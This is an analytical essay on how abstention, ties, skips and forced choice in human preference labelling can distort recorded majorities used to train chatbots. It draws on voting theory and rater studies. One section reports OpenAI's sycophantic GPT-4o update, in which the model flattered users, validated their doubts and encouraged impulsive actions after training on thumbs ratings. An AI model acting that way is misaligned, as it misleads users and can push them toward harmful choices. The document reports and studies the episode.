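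The model assumes that voters care only about the result, correctly estimate the chance that their vote will decide it, and differ in how much they have at stake. Each voter has a private cost of voting, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, but no group of voters has a cost of exactly zero. The most important assumption is that this cost is unrelated to which side a voter is on or how much they have at stake.

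A person votes if the cost is below their stake multiplied by their pivotality. In a large election pivotality is tiny, so only people with very low costs vote. Near zero, the number of people below a given cost is roughly proportional to that cost, which means that doubling someone's stake doubles their chance of voting. This gives

votes for A / votes for B ≈ (total stake of A's supporters / total stake of B's supporters) × (pivotality of an A vote / pivotality of a B vote)

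The last factor favours the side that is behind, since an extra vote for that side is more likely to affect the result. It narrows the lead but can't reverse it. If A had the greater total stake and still got fewer votes, both factors on the right would be above 1 and the ratio on the left would be below 1, which is impossible.

One of Krishna and Morgan's examples has an average of 100 eligible voters. Two-thirds prefer A, with an average stake of 1/3, and one-third prefer B, with a stake of 1. The total stakes are about 22 for A and 33 for B, so B is the better choice on the utilitarian standard, which adds up everyone's benefit. Voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/3. Solving their equations gives a turnout of about 10% among A's supporters and 25% among B's, or roughly 6.4 votes to 8.5. B's supporters turn out at 2.6 times the rate of A's, more than the 2 times needed to reverse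 a two-thirds majority. B wins about 70% of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the electorate grows. A 90% majority also loses a large election if the other 10% care more than nine times as much.

The result holds only for simple majorities. If A needs two-thirds of the votes to win, the outcome weights B's supporters four times as heavily as A's. The higher threshold directly disadvantages A, and it also gives B's supporters more chances to be pivotal, so more of them vote. A developer who accepts a label only when two-thirds of raters agree therefore can't rely on this theorem.

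Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010), in *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, also find that a voting cost can improve the outcome by screening out people who hardly care, provided there are enough of them and the average stake is high enough. In the model Faravelli and Man (2020) present in *Generalized majority rules*, if the level of support for each side is known in advance, choosing the expected majority without a vote eventually beats every voting rule as the population grows.

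Krishna and Morgan reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Meir and Ghalme's trivial equilibrium, although both use the calculus of voting. The conclusions differ because of who finds voting least burdensome. Turnout measures how much people care if the burden of voting is unrelated to their preferences, but if one side has more people for whom voting is no burden, turnout measures that imbalance instead.

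### What makes a paid rater skip

A paid rater has little reason to think about being decisive. They usually don't know how many others will judge the comparison or whether the label will have any effect on the chatbot. The benefit p × V is close to zero, and pay takes its place. A rater records a label if

w + D ≥ G

where w is what the rater earns by labelling instead of skipping, which is nothing if the contractor pays equally for both. G covers the effort, the risk that the contractor rejects the work, and any distress that the content causes.

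The near-tied equilibria therefore don't carry over to paid raters, who can't see the margin and so can't respond to it. Raters also can't stay away to keep a vote below its quorum, as opponents of a motion can. But the problem that taking part is harder for some people than for others does carry over. In the parking-fine example, long texts put off the second-language readers, most of whom preferred A, so they responded less often however strong their preference.

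Time limits make such differences matter more. In a survey of data workers by the US union CWA, more than half of those with a set average time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Among all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had inadequate training. These are workers' own assessments, published by a union that represents their interests, but they suggest that many raters face obstacles unrelated to how much they care about the answers.

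A rushed rater may still choose a label instead of skipping. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that under time pressure, raters may fall back on superficial features of an answer. In the costly-voting models, everyone who votes backs the option they prefer, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's uninformed voters depart from their own opinion only as a deliberate strategy, so neither theory covers labels picked in a hurry.

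Distress is another reason to abstain that may affect some raters more than others. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, from September 2025, describes Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst" and found herself checking violent and sexually explicit AI output. She had dozens of tasks a day, with about ten minutes for each, and suffered anxiety and panic attacks. If a comparison includes a disturbing answer, the raters who most want to reject that answer may also be the most likely to skip the comparison. That would be informative abstention, and it would make the disturbing answer look more popular than it is.

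Strain is still only a plausible risk for preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most evidence of it comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. Google told The Guardian, in a response quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

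The swing voter's curse applies better to raters, though they don't need to reason about pivotal votes. They only need to recognise that they know too little to judge a comparison and expect someone better informed to judge it. Google's contractor GlobalLogic once had a rule that raters should skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from December 2024, reports that this rule was reversed. According to Android Authority, the new guidance told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the expertise. They could skip a prompt only if it was missing a lot of information or contained harmful content that required a consent form.

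One contractor objected that skipping had let raters pass prompts on to people who knew more. The theory supports this objection only if the prompts reach such people. Suppose one rater in ten can check a piece of code, and the contractor collects three labels per comparison from raters chosen at random. About 73% of comparisons then get no label from anyone who can check the code. Skipping helps if the contractor sends each skipped comparison to another rater, and if raters recognise when they can't judge it, since those who are wrong but confident will still give a label.

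### Users with a feedback button

A chatbot user who sees a thumbs-up button is more like a voter. Clicking is voluntary and unpaid, it takes a little effort, and the user knows many other people use the product. So a user who cares only about how the model develops has almost no reason to click.

The trivial equilibrium is the closest match to chatbot feedback buttons. Most of the ratings would come from people who find clicking no trouble, perhaps because they enjoy it or feel that they owe the developer a response. Those people may not like the same answers as everyone else. The near-tied equilibria are a poor match here too, because feedback buttons don't normally show a running count. Some users may also click for reasons the theory doesn't cover, such as expecting a thumbs-down to improve the next answer they get. They are using the click to instruct the chatbot, so other users' clicks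 don't matter to them.

*Feedback by Design* (2026) gives more direct evidence about why users stay silent. It identifies four barriers to giving feedback in conversations with chatbots: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. It then compares ordinary ChatGPT with a version that helped users refer back to earlier parts of the conversation, check the model's reasoning and exchange clarifications with it. Users of the modified version gave significantly more feedback, which was also more specific and relevant. The study covers feedback in general, so it can't show how many comparisons would have a different winner if more raters responded. But if a better interface draws out more feedback, at least some users' silence is due to feedback being hard to give.

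### Is a departure from the population majority a fault?

Krishna and Morgan supply the best argument for leaving the recorded majority alone. Suppose that, among the 100 people judging the parking-fine answers, each of A's sixty supporters would gain 1 if the chatbot gave their preferred answer, while each of B's forty supporters would gain 2. The total gain is 60 for A and 80 for B. The response rates of 40% for A's supporters and 75% for B's are then roughly what we would expect if people respond in proportion to how much they care. B's recorded majority of 30 to 24 is right on the utilitarian standard, and a developer who "corrects" it to A makes people worse off overall. Forcing everyone to answer would do the same harm, because it would count weak preferences as much as strong ones.

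But the same rates could come from unequal effort. Suppose everyone has the same stake, but A's supporters need twice as much effort to judge the comparison as B's do. In Krishna and Morgan's approximation, doubling the effort a group needs halves the number of its members who fall below any low effort threshold, and so halves the group's weight. A's sixty supporters then count as thirty against B's forty, and B wins even though its total benefit is smaller. In the published version of the theorem, Krishna and Morgan (2015) say that outcomes can fail the utilitarian standard when the theorem's conditions on the distributions don't hold.

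For paid raters, the link between caring and responding is also weaker than the theorem requires. In the model, strength of preference affects turnout through p × V, which is close to zero for someone paid by the task. A strong preference might still make a comparison quicker to judge, but so would familiarity with the subject. Users who click a button may be expressing strong feelings, but these could be about the product, the company or a bad day rather than the difference between two answers.

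A developer who wants to give intense preferences more weight needs evidence that the raters who abstained cared less. A skip alone can't show this, because raters may skip when they are indifferent, confused or out of time, and all these skips are recorded the same way. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer is more direct, but it still misses everyone who doesn't reply.

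## Judging how much is missing from each source of labels

Paid raters choose an answer in most of the comparisons they see. Visitors to public comparison sites choose one much less often, and users with a feedback button almost never click it. A developer can use these rates to help estimate how far a recorded majority could be from the population majority. It also matters whether the rate varies with the preference itself or only with something else, such as a rater's age or the difficulty of the question.

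### Paid comparisons

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Participants earned £9 an hour and came from Prolific, which recruits people for paid research and employs the three researchers. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or a tie, both overall and on each of four narrower qualities.

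About 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", although the same people judged the same conversations. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little basis for judging safety. Either way, the wording of a question can change the number of missing preferences far more than the choice of raters does.

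Ties also became more common with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Ties on reasoning and task performance rose from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group.

Older and younger people also preferred different models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among the youngest Americans and fifth among the oldest. In the UK, it came second among the youngest people and tenth among the oldest.

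If a developer drops the ties, older people's preferences therefore count for less, but the age difference in ties can reverse only very close results. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older raters judge a comparison, and everyone who reports a tie has a slight preference. Dropping the ties leaves 903 labels from the younger group and 875 from the older one, or 50.8% and 49.2% of the record. Even if every younger rater preferred A and every older rater preferred B, A would lead by only 1.6 points. If 60% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones preferred A, A's recorded share would be 50.2% instead of 50%.

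That calculation assumes raters who record a tie have the same leanings as everyone else their age. If they don't, the error can be larger. Suppose 520 of 1,000 raters prefer A and 480 prefer B, but 100 of them record a tie. If 75 of those 100 lean towards A, the remaining labels favour B by 455 to 445. HUMAINE did not ask raters who recorded a tie which way they leaned, so we know its tie rate varies with age but not whether it varies with the hidden preference.

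Some of the age difference may also come from the models people saw. Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each demographic group, and an algorithm chose the pairs of models whose outcome was hardest to predict. Older and younger participants may therefore have judged different pairs, some more closely matched than others.

HUMAINE's low tie rate covers only people who took part. If a contractor invites ten people for every one who joins, and those who join give a preference 90% of the time, the response rate among the people invited is 9%. To judge how much is missing, a developer needs the number of invitations as well as the number of ties.

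### Paid workers who may skip

Evidence on skips comes from a different kind of task, sorting texts into categories. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired workers on the freelance site Upwork for *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. Ten workers sorted 3,000 complaints about financial products, another ten sorted 3,000 news articles, and nine sorted 3,000 film plots. The instructions were to enter 0 to abstain when unsure.

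On average, workers skipped 7.9% of the complaints, 3.4% of the articles and 3.0% of the film plots. A low skip rate did not mean that they knew the answers, since they skipped film plots least often but only about 57% of their labels for them were right, compared with 79% for complaints. Many workers evidently guessed or were wrong without realising it. Preference labels have no answer key to check for such mistakes.

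Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, looked more closely at 2,999 of the complaints. The ten workers' response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. Workers also responded less often to harder complaints, with difficulty measured by how uncertain a statistical classifier's prediction of the category was. They labelled 97.2% of the easiest tenth of complaints and 82.7% of the hardest tenth, so they skipped the hardest about six times as often as the easiest.

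The workers were sorting complaints into categories, and each complaint had a correct one, so they never had to judge which of two answers was better, as preference raters do. The data show that skipping varies with the worker and with how hard the complaint is to classify. They do not show that it varies with the answer the worker would have given, and Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that, among complaints with the same text features, it doesn't.

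The range is still useful for estimating the risk. If A's supporters responded at 75% and B's at 97%, the ratio of 1.29 would reverse a majority of up to 56%. That is a pessimistic case, because it puts the most and least responsive workers on opposite sides. A hard comparison can lose labels from both sides equally, which favours neither answer, but difficulty causes bias when one side finds the comparison harder, as the second-language readers did with the parking-fine answers.

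### Public comparison sites

On the public site Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" another 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes favoured neither answer.

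The true rate of abstention is higher, because the log contains only comparisons that received a vote. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, released data from a section of the same site for models that search the web. That section collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks, so about 47% of conversations have no vote. If visitors to the main site voted at the same rate, only about a third of its conversations would yield a choice between the two answers.

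Ties are most common where a few missing preferences could change the winner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. Among pairs whose decisive votes were close to evenly split, the median was 21.1%. We would expect this if people vote for a tie when they see little difference.

How often raters tie or skip also depends on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used a language model to score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from the site, by then called LMArena. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts, probably because both models could answer them, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts, where both answers can match the correct one. The complaint workers, by contrast, skipped hard items most often. A developer who adds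 ties and skips together may therefore be combining people who saw two equally good answers with people who couldn't judge either answer.

Chatbot Arena also offers some indirect evidence on whether people who decline to choose would have preferred a particular answer. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of unchanged models rose by about 14 percentage points in just over seven months. Nearly all of this increase came from votes that would previously have picked a winner. Among the votes that still picked one, the stronger model's share stayed at about two-thirds, with a 95% interval of 1.9 points either way.

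If everyone who stopped choosing had favoured the stronger model, its share of the remaining choices would have fallen to about 58%. The share stayed flat, which suggests that the people who stopped choosing had much the same preferences as those who continued, assuming preferences didn't change over those months. The share is also an average over many pairs of models, so opposite biases on different pairs could cancel out, and it excludes visitors who never voted.

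The same data show that a measured rate soon goes out of date. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 14 pairs of unchanged models that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters also became harsher over time, so keeping the same raters would not have kept the rate constant.

Even the votes visitors cast represent them unequally. On the pairs of unchanged models, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. Counting one person's preference many times can distort the majority in the same way as leaving out another person's.

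Quality checks remove further votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that ran for four days at an AI conference in San Francisco and online. Of 1,685 votes, 394 failed the checks, which included whether the voter had had time to read both answers. The remaining votes included 159 ties and 129 verdicts of "both are bad". A developer who counted only those two options would miss more than half of the votes that yielded no usable preference.

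The French government's comparison site shows how hard it can be to correct for people missing from the data. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site, which is voluntary and requires no account, has collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. One conversation can contain several prompts, so dividing the votes by the prompts doesn't give a response rate. The site collects no information on age, education or occupation, so the votes can't be weighted to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues say that its users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that many avoid entering work questions because the site may publish them. Requiring an account might reveal who is missing, but could also put more people off.

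### Feedback buttons

Nam and colleagues found that users rated only 0.6% of the coding assistant's turns at Google. About 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%, contained at least one rating. If half the ratings were thumbs-up, the worst-case bounds on the share of all turns that users would have rated positively would be 0.3% and 99.7%. For conversations, the bounds would be 1% and 99%.

Some users are missing even from these rates. The study sampled people who had made more than ten requests (about the median), so it left out those who tried the assistant a few times and gave up. Among the users it included, those who wrote more negative messages during one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (the correlation was 0.15). People stop using a tool for many reasons, but if dissatisfied users leave, later ratings come from a more satisfied group.

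Some products get more feedback than this. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied conversations from 2022 with BlenderBot 3, an early public chatbot from Meta. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained one, but users rated only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. Written feedback is also rare. *Feedback by Design* cites a study that found it in 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or just under 4%.

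BlenderBot's data include an unusually direct check on messages that users left unrated. Xu and colleagues paid other people to judge samples of rated and unrated messages, with three judges for each message, and these judges called 82.5% of the unrated messages good. The users' own ratings would suggest that the chatbot was good only about half the time, since they gave nearly as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up.

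Part of that gap comes from different standards, since the paid judges also approved of many messages that users had disliked. A fair comparison needs the same judges for both rated and ignored messages. When the paid judges' verdicts are weighted by how often users gave each kind of rating, just under 70% of the rated messages were good. So the messages users rated were worse, on average, than those they ignored. Feedback therefore made the chatbot look worse than it was, although the evidence concerns single messages rather than comparisons.

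The table applies the worst-case bounds to each source's average rate. The last column gives the share of recorded preferences that one side needs to keep its majority whatever the missing preferences are.

| Source | What counts as abstention | Rate | Share needed to rule out a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues, overall winner | Tie | 10% | 56% |
| Petrova and colleagues, trust and safety | Tie | 65% | No share is enough |
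| Chen, Zheng and Zhu | Tie or "both are bad" | 36% of votes | 78% |
| *RSI Arena* | Tie, "both are bad" or failed check | 40% of votes | 84% |
| Miroyan and colleagues | No vote | 47% of conversations | 95% |
| Xu and colleagues | No thumbs rating | 95.5% of messages | No share is enough |
| Nam and colleagues | No thumbs rating | 99.4% of turns | No share is enough |

These thresholds apply only to people who had already reached the comparison or the button, and would be higher for the whole rater population. They are also calculated as if every tie hid a preference, which is too pessimistic when people see no difference.

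None of these studies asked the people who skipped, marked a tie or stayed silent which answer they would have chosen. The BlenderBot study came closest, but its judges were different people giving their own opinions. The claim that abstention reverses majorities in preference labelling is therefore an inference from voting theory, response rates and differences between groups. The evidence makes reversals plausible but doesn't show how often they happen.

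### Thumbs ratings in GPT-4o's training

A sparse signal can still affect a model that many people use. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

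The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

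OpenAI does not attribute the episode to users who gave no rating. The users who clicked may have liked being agreed with, and those who did not click might have liked it too. In that case, full participation would have produced the same signal.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

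Using thumbs ratings both to train and to test a model is risky, whatever the reason they are biased. If people who dislike flattery rarely click, or if people click for answers that please them only briefly, the same error can affect both training and testing. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

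## Choosing which answers a rater may give

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Forty prefer A, 35 prefer B and 25 have no preference. If the form offers only A and B, those 25 still have to pick one. If 17 of them pick B, because it is longer or because they saw it first, and the other eight pick A, B wins the recorded vote 52 to 48 even though more raters prefer A. The result still meets any participation quorum, because every rater responded.

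A leads among the 75 people who have a preference, though neither answer has a majority of the whole population. Forced choice has reversed that lead without anyone skipping.

The reversal depends on the 25 raters sharing a habit. If each of them flipped a coin instead, the lead would shrink on average, but B would win only about 11% of the time and tie about 10%. Showing the two answers in random order cancels out a habit of picking the first one, on average. It doesn't cancel out a habit of picking the longer one, because B is longer in either position.

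The main alternatives to forced choice keep more information, but each has its own weakness:

| Format | What the record keeps | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| A or B only (forced choice) | The direction of every preference, however slight | Guesses and habits look like preferences |
| A, B or tie | The number of raters who report no preference | Raters mark a tie to avoid a hard decision or to hide that they can't judge |
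| A, B, "equally good", "equally bad" or "cannot judge" | Whether a tied pair was good or bad, and who lacked the knowledge to compare it | More options to read, and raters may draw the lines between them differently |
| A, B or a free skip | The number of skips, if the software logs them | Raters skip for unrelated reasons, or overlook the skip and guess |

The case for forced choice is that slight preferences are still preferences, and a tie option gives raters an easy way to avoid working them out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how stable slight preferences are. Raters used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Some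 of the slight preferences that didn't hold may have moved only to "about the same", so a slight preference is probably better than a coin flip, though not by much. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons, which left out everyone whose preference was slight.

### A skip that nobody uses

Survey researchers have compared letting people skip a question with offering an explicit "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half saw a "don't know" option. The other half had no such option but were told before the survey began that they could leave questions blank. They left 10 of 19,240 answers blank, while the group with the "don't know" option gave no opinion 2,868 times, or 15%.

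If raters don't notice the option to skip, or don't feel free to use it, they are in practice forced to choose. Clear instructions seem to help, since the Upwork workers, whose instructions explained how to skip, did so far more often.

When people could answer "don't know", majority support for a policy option disappeared on three of the eight questions. For example, most people wanted to abolish the US estate tax when that option was missing, but when it was offered, 38.5% chose it, more than chose either side. One person who had answered "don't know" later got the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

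Offering a "don't know" option moved the balance of opinion among people who took a side by only about one point on average, which could be chance. The effect was much larger for people who knew little about politics. About half of them wanted to keep the estate tax when they had no "don't know" option, compared with 39% when they had one. On infrastructure spending and abortion, the option changed whether the least or the best informed people appeared more supportive.

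Comparing chatbot answers differs from answering policy questions because the rater has both texts on the screen. But if less informed raters guess more often here too, forced choice would make their preferences look more evenly split than they are. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to forced choice or to a format that allows abstention.

Offering an explicit option can also lose real preferences. Elkjær and Wlezien describe earlier research, led by Jon Krosnick, which found that offering "don't know" encourages people to avoid the work of forming an opinion. They also cite evidence that people use it to avoid giving unpopular answers on subjects such as racial integration. If raters use a tie or "cannot judge" to avoid unpopular answers, the result is informative abstention, which will tend to favour the socially acceptable answer.

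### Finding out why a rater skipped

Raters may press a skip button for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response. A rater who sees no difference between the answers has no preference to record. One who doesn't understand the subject needs an explanation, or the comparison should go to someone else. One who refuses to read the material may have a strong preference, but the developer shouldn't press for it. One who is short of time may need only another minute.

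Return to the 100 raters, and suppose the form records 40 labels for A, 35 for B and 25 skips. A's lead of five is smaller than the number of skips, so on the worst-case bounds the silent raters could reverse it. Now suppose each rater who skips has to choose a reason:

| Reason for skipping | Raters | Could the skip hide a preference? |
|---|---|---|
| "I see no difference" | 16 | No, if the reason is accurate |
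| "I can't judge this" | 5 | Not yet, but an explanation might produce one |
| "I don't want to view this" | 1 | Yes |
| "I ran out of time" | 3 | Yes |

At most four raters are withholding a preference they already have, so A's lead is safe. If the developer also wants to count what the other five would prefer after an explanation, nine preferences are missing and the lead is not safe. The developer can't do either calculation without the raters' reasons for abstaining, but those reasons don't determine which of these populations the labels should represent.

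A reason for skipping has to be quick to give. If a label takes one click and a skip takes three, a hurried rater will guess. Raters may also choose whichever reason seems least likely to count against them, so some who choose "I see no difference" may just not want to admit that they were lost or slow. Paying raters the same whichever reason they give makes that less likely.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a form with four answers: A, B, "tie", and "both bad / cannot judge". The instructions told raters that they didn't have to force a preference between equivalent answers. But the last option groups raters who are sure that both answers are wrong with raters who can't tell. If both answers are wrong, the model needs better answers, but if the rater can't tell, the comparison needs a different rater. A fifth option would separate these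 cases, though the developer would still have to decide how each kind of tie should affect the training of the reward model.

### Labels with no preference behind them

An answer from someone who has no opinion is called a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when researchers repeated a political question months later, many people gave answers almost unrelated to their first ones. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in the datasets PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

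Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Many of those differences could be reasonable. The chatbot's responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, and raters can reasonably score two different responses differently. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they are a fairer test of consistency. On those, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and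 0 to a reworded version.

The strictest test in PRISM left 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to the same response from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 to be non-attitudes, including the stock greeting with three very different scores. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such a reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four of the remaining cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking.

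The best-known result, that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

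The ratio is well below 1 when the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly, and near 1 when the theme makes no difference to the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But a high ratio can also come from careful reading. Two prompts about self-injury can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A rater who scores one 10 and the other 95 tends to have a higher ratio than a rater who scores every such prompt 90.

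The filter also changes which opinions count. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (the correlation was −0.65), so removing them makes the record stricter. The stricter record is more accurate if their scores were guesses, but if they really were more tolerant, the developer has created informative abstention by deleting one side of a disagreement. The 18.6% therefore supports warning both that labels without a real preference behind them can change a majority and that trying to remove those labels can change it too.

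In a simulation with five raters per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Because leaving out either half can change the majority, a change doesn't show which half was right. Age, sex, income and politics explained very little of the inconsistency, so filtering by consistency is unlikely to remove a whole demographic group, though it can still remove a point of view.

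Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often raters use these options, and not penalising them for it. They also suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 labels. But judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, so at a 5% rate the person has to label 300 to 400 items. Repeating items suits long-term paid raters better than visitors who judge a few comparisons and leave.

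### Paying raters to skip when unsure

An "unsure" button doesn't help much if raters lose money by pressing it. Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, noted that workers paid by volume may answer questions they aren't qualified for even when they can skip them.

Two years earlier, Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, had designed a payment rule to prevent this. The employer hides some questions with known answers, called *gold standard* questions, among the rest, and chooses a confidence level T below which workers should skip. The worker's pay starts at a small sum. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With three gold questions, T = ½ and a maximum of 80 cents, pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

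Suppose a worker believes that an answer has probability p of being right. Giving it multiplies the expected pay by

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping leaves the worker's pay unchanged, so answering pays better only if p is greater than T. Because workers don't know which questions are gold, the same reasoning applies to all of them. With only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least ½, so T must be above ½ for anyone to skip. At T = 0.75, a worker who is 60% sure would cut their expected pay by a fifth by answering.

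Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that both rewards skipping at the chosen threshold and pays the minimum to a rater who gets every attempted gold question wrong. It also pays little for random clicking. With three two-option gold questions and a maximum payment of 80 cents, a rater who guesses every answer can expect 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under a rule that pays for each correct answer.

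Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, with 35 workers for each version of each task. Individual workers under the rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who could not skip and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. The total cost was similar or lower. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they also took majority votes among three to eleven workers. In most cases the skip version had a lower error rate, often by half or more, even though it collected fewer answers.

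Shah and Zhou called these experiments preliminary because workers used an unfamiliar rule only briefly and for small sums. The comparison also changed both the answer options and the payment, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have come from an "I'm not sure" button alone.

The rule doesn't transfer to preferences, because it needs questions with correct answers. If a developer used the majority label from earlier raters as the answer key, raters who think they are in the minority would either skip or misreport their preference, and the recorded majority would grow. Suppose T is 0.75 and a rater clearly prefers B, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the key is A. Labelling B multiplies the rater's expected pay by 0.4, labelling A by 0.93 and skipping by 1, so the rater skips. If the rater is 80% sure that the key is A, labelling A pays best.

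The rule could still work for comparisons with a checkable answer, such as which of two programs runs. Those are the cases where the theory of the swing voter's curse supports letting uninformed people abstain.

Li and colleagues' method for combining answers has a similar limit. It assumes that workers who skip less are more skilled, and gives them more weight. If answers are right 80% of the time on average, someone who answers five questions gets about 2.4 times the weight of someone who answers one. In the parking-fine comparison, this would further reduce the influence of second-language readers, who skip because the text is long.

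Other payment rules don't require known answers. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes one for comparisons, in which a rater gets a bonus for agreeing with one other rater's report and a penalty for agreeing with another's. If those two reports are suitably chosen, honesty is the best strategy when everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes that each rater's own preference is a good predictor of what others will report. This is reasonable when raters broadly share a ranking, but a rater who knows that their taste is unusual may earn more by hiding it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), which develops another rule of this kind, warns that rewarding effort may disadvantage people who have little time or don't know the task well.

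For matters of taste, the simplest approach is to pay the same for a label, a tie and a skip. Some raters will then skip too often, but a developer can detect this from their skip rates and discuss it with them, whereas guesses are much harder to find afterwards.

### Declining distressing material

The AI rater Rachael Sawyer told The Guardian that nobody warned her about the violent and sexual material in her work or asked her to sign a consent form. Raters should be able to decline such work by saying "I don't want to view this", without losing pay or having to explain further.

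A developer still needs to know that someone declined. Suppose 100 raters are asked to compare two accounts of an attack, one restrained and one graphic, and 55 would prefer the restrained one. Thirty raters decline to read the accounts, including 25 who would have chosen the restrained one. The recorded vote is then 40 to 30 for the graphic account. If the software sends the comparison to other raters until it has enough labels, without recording the 30 refusals, the result looks complete.

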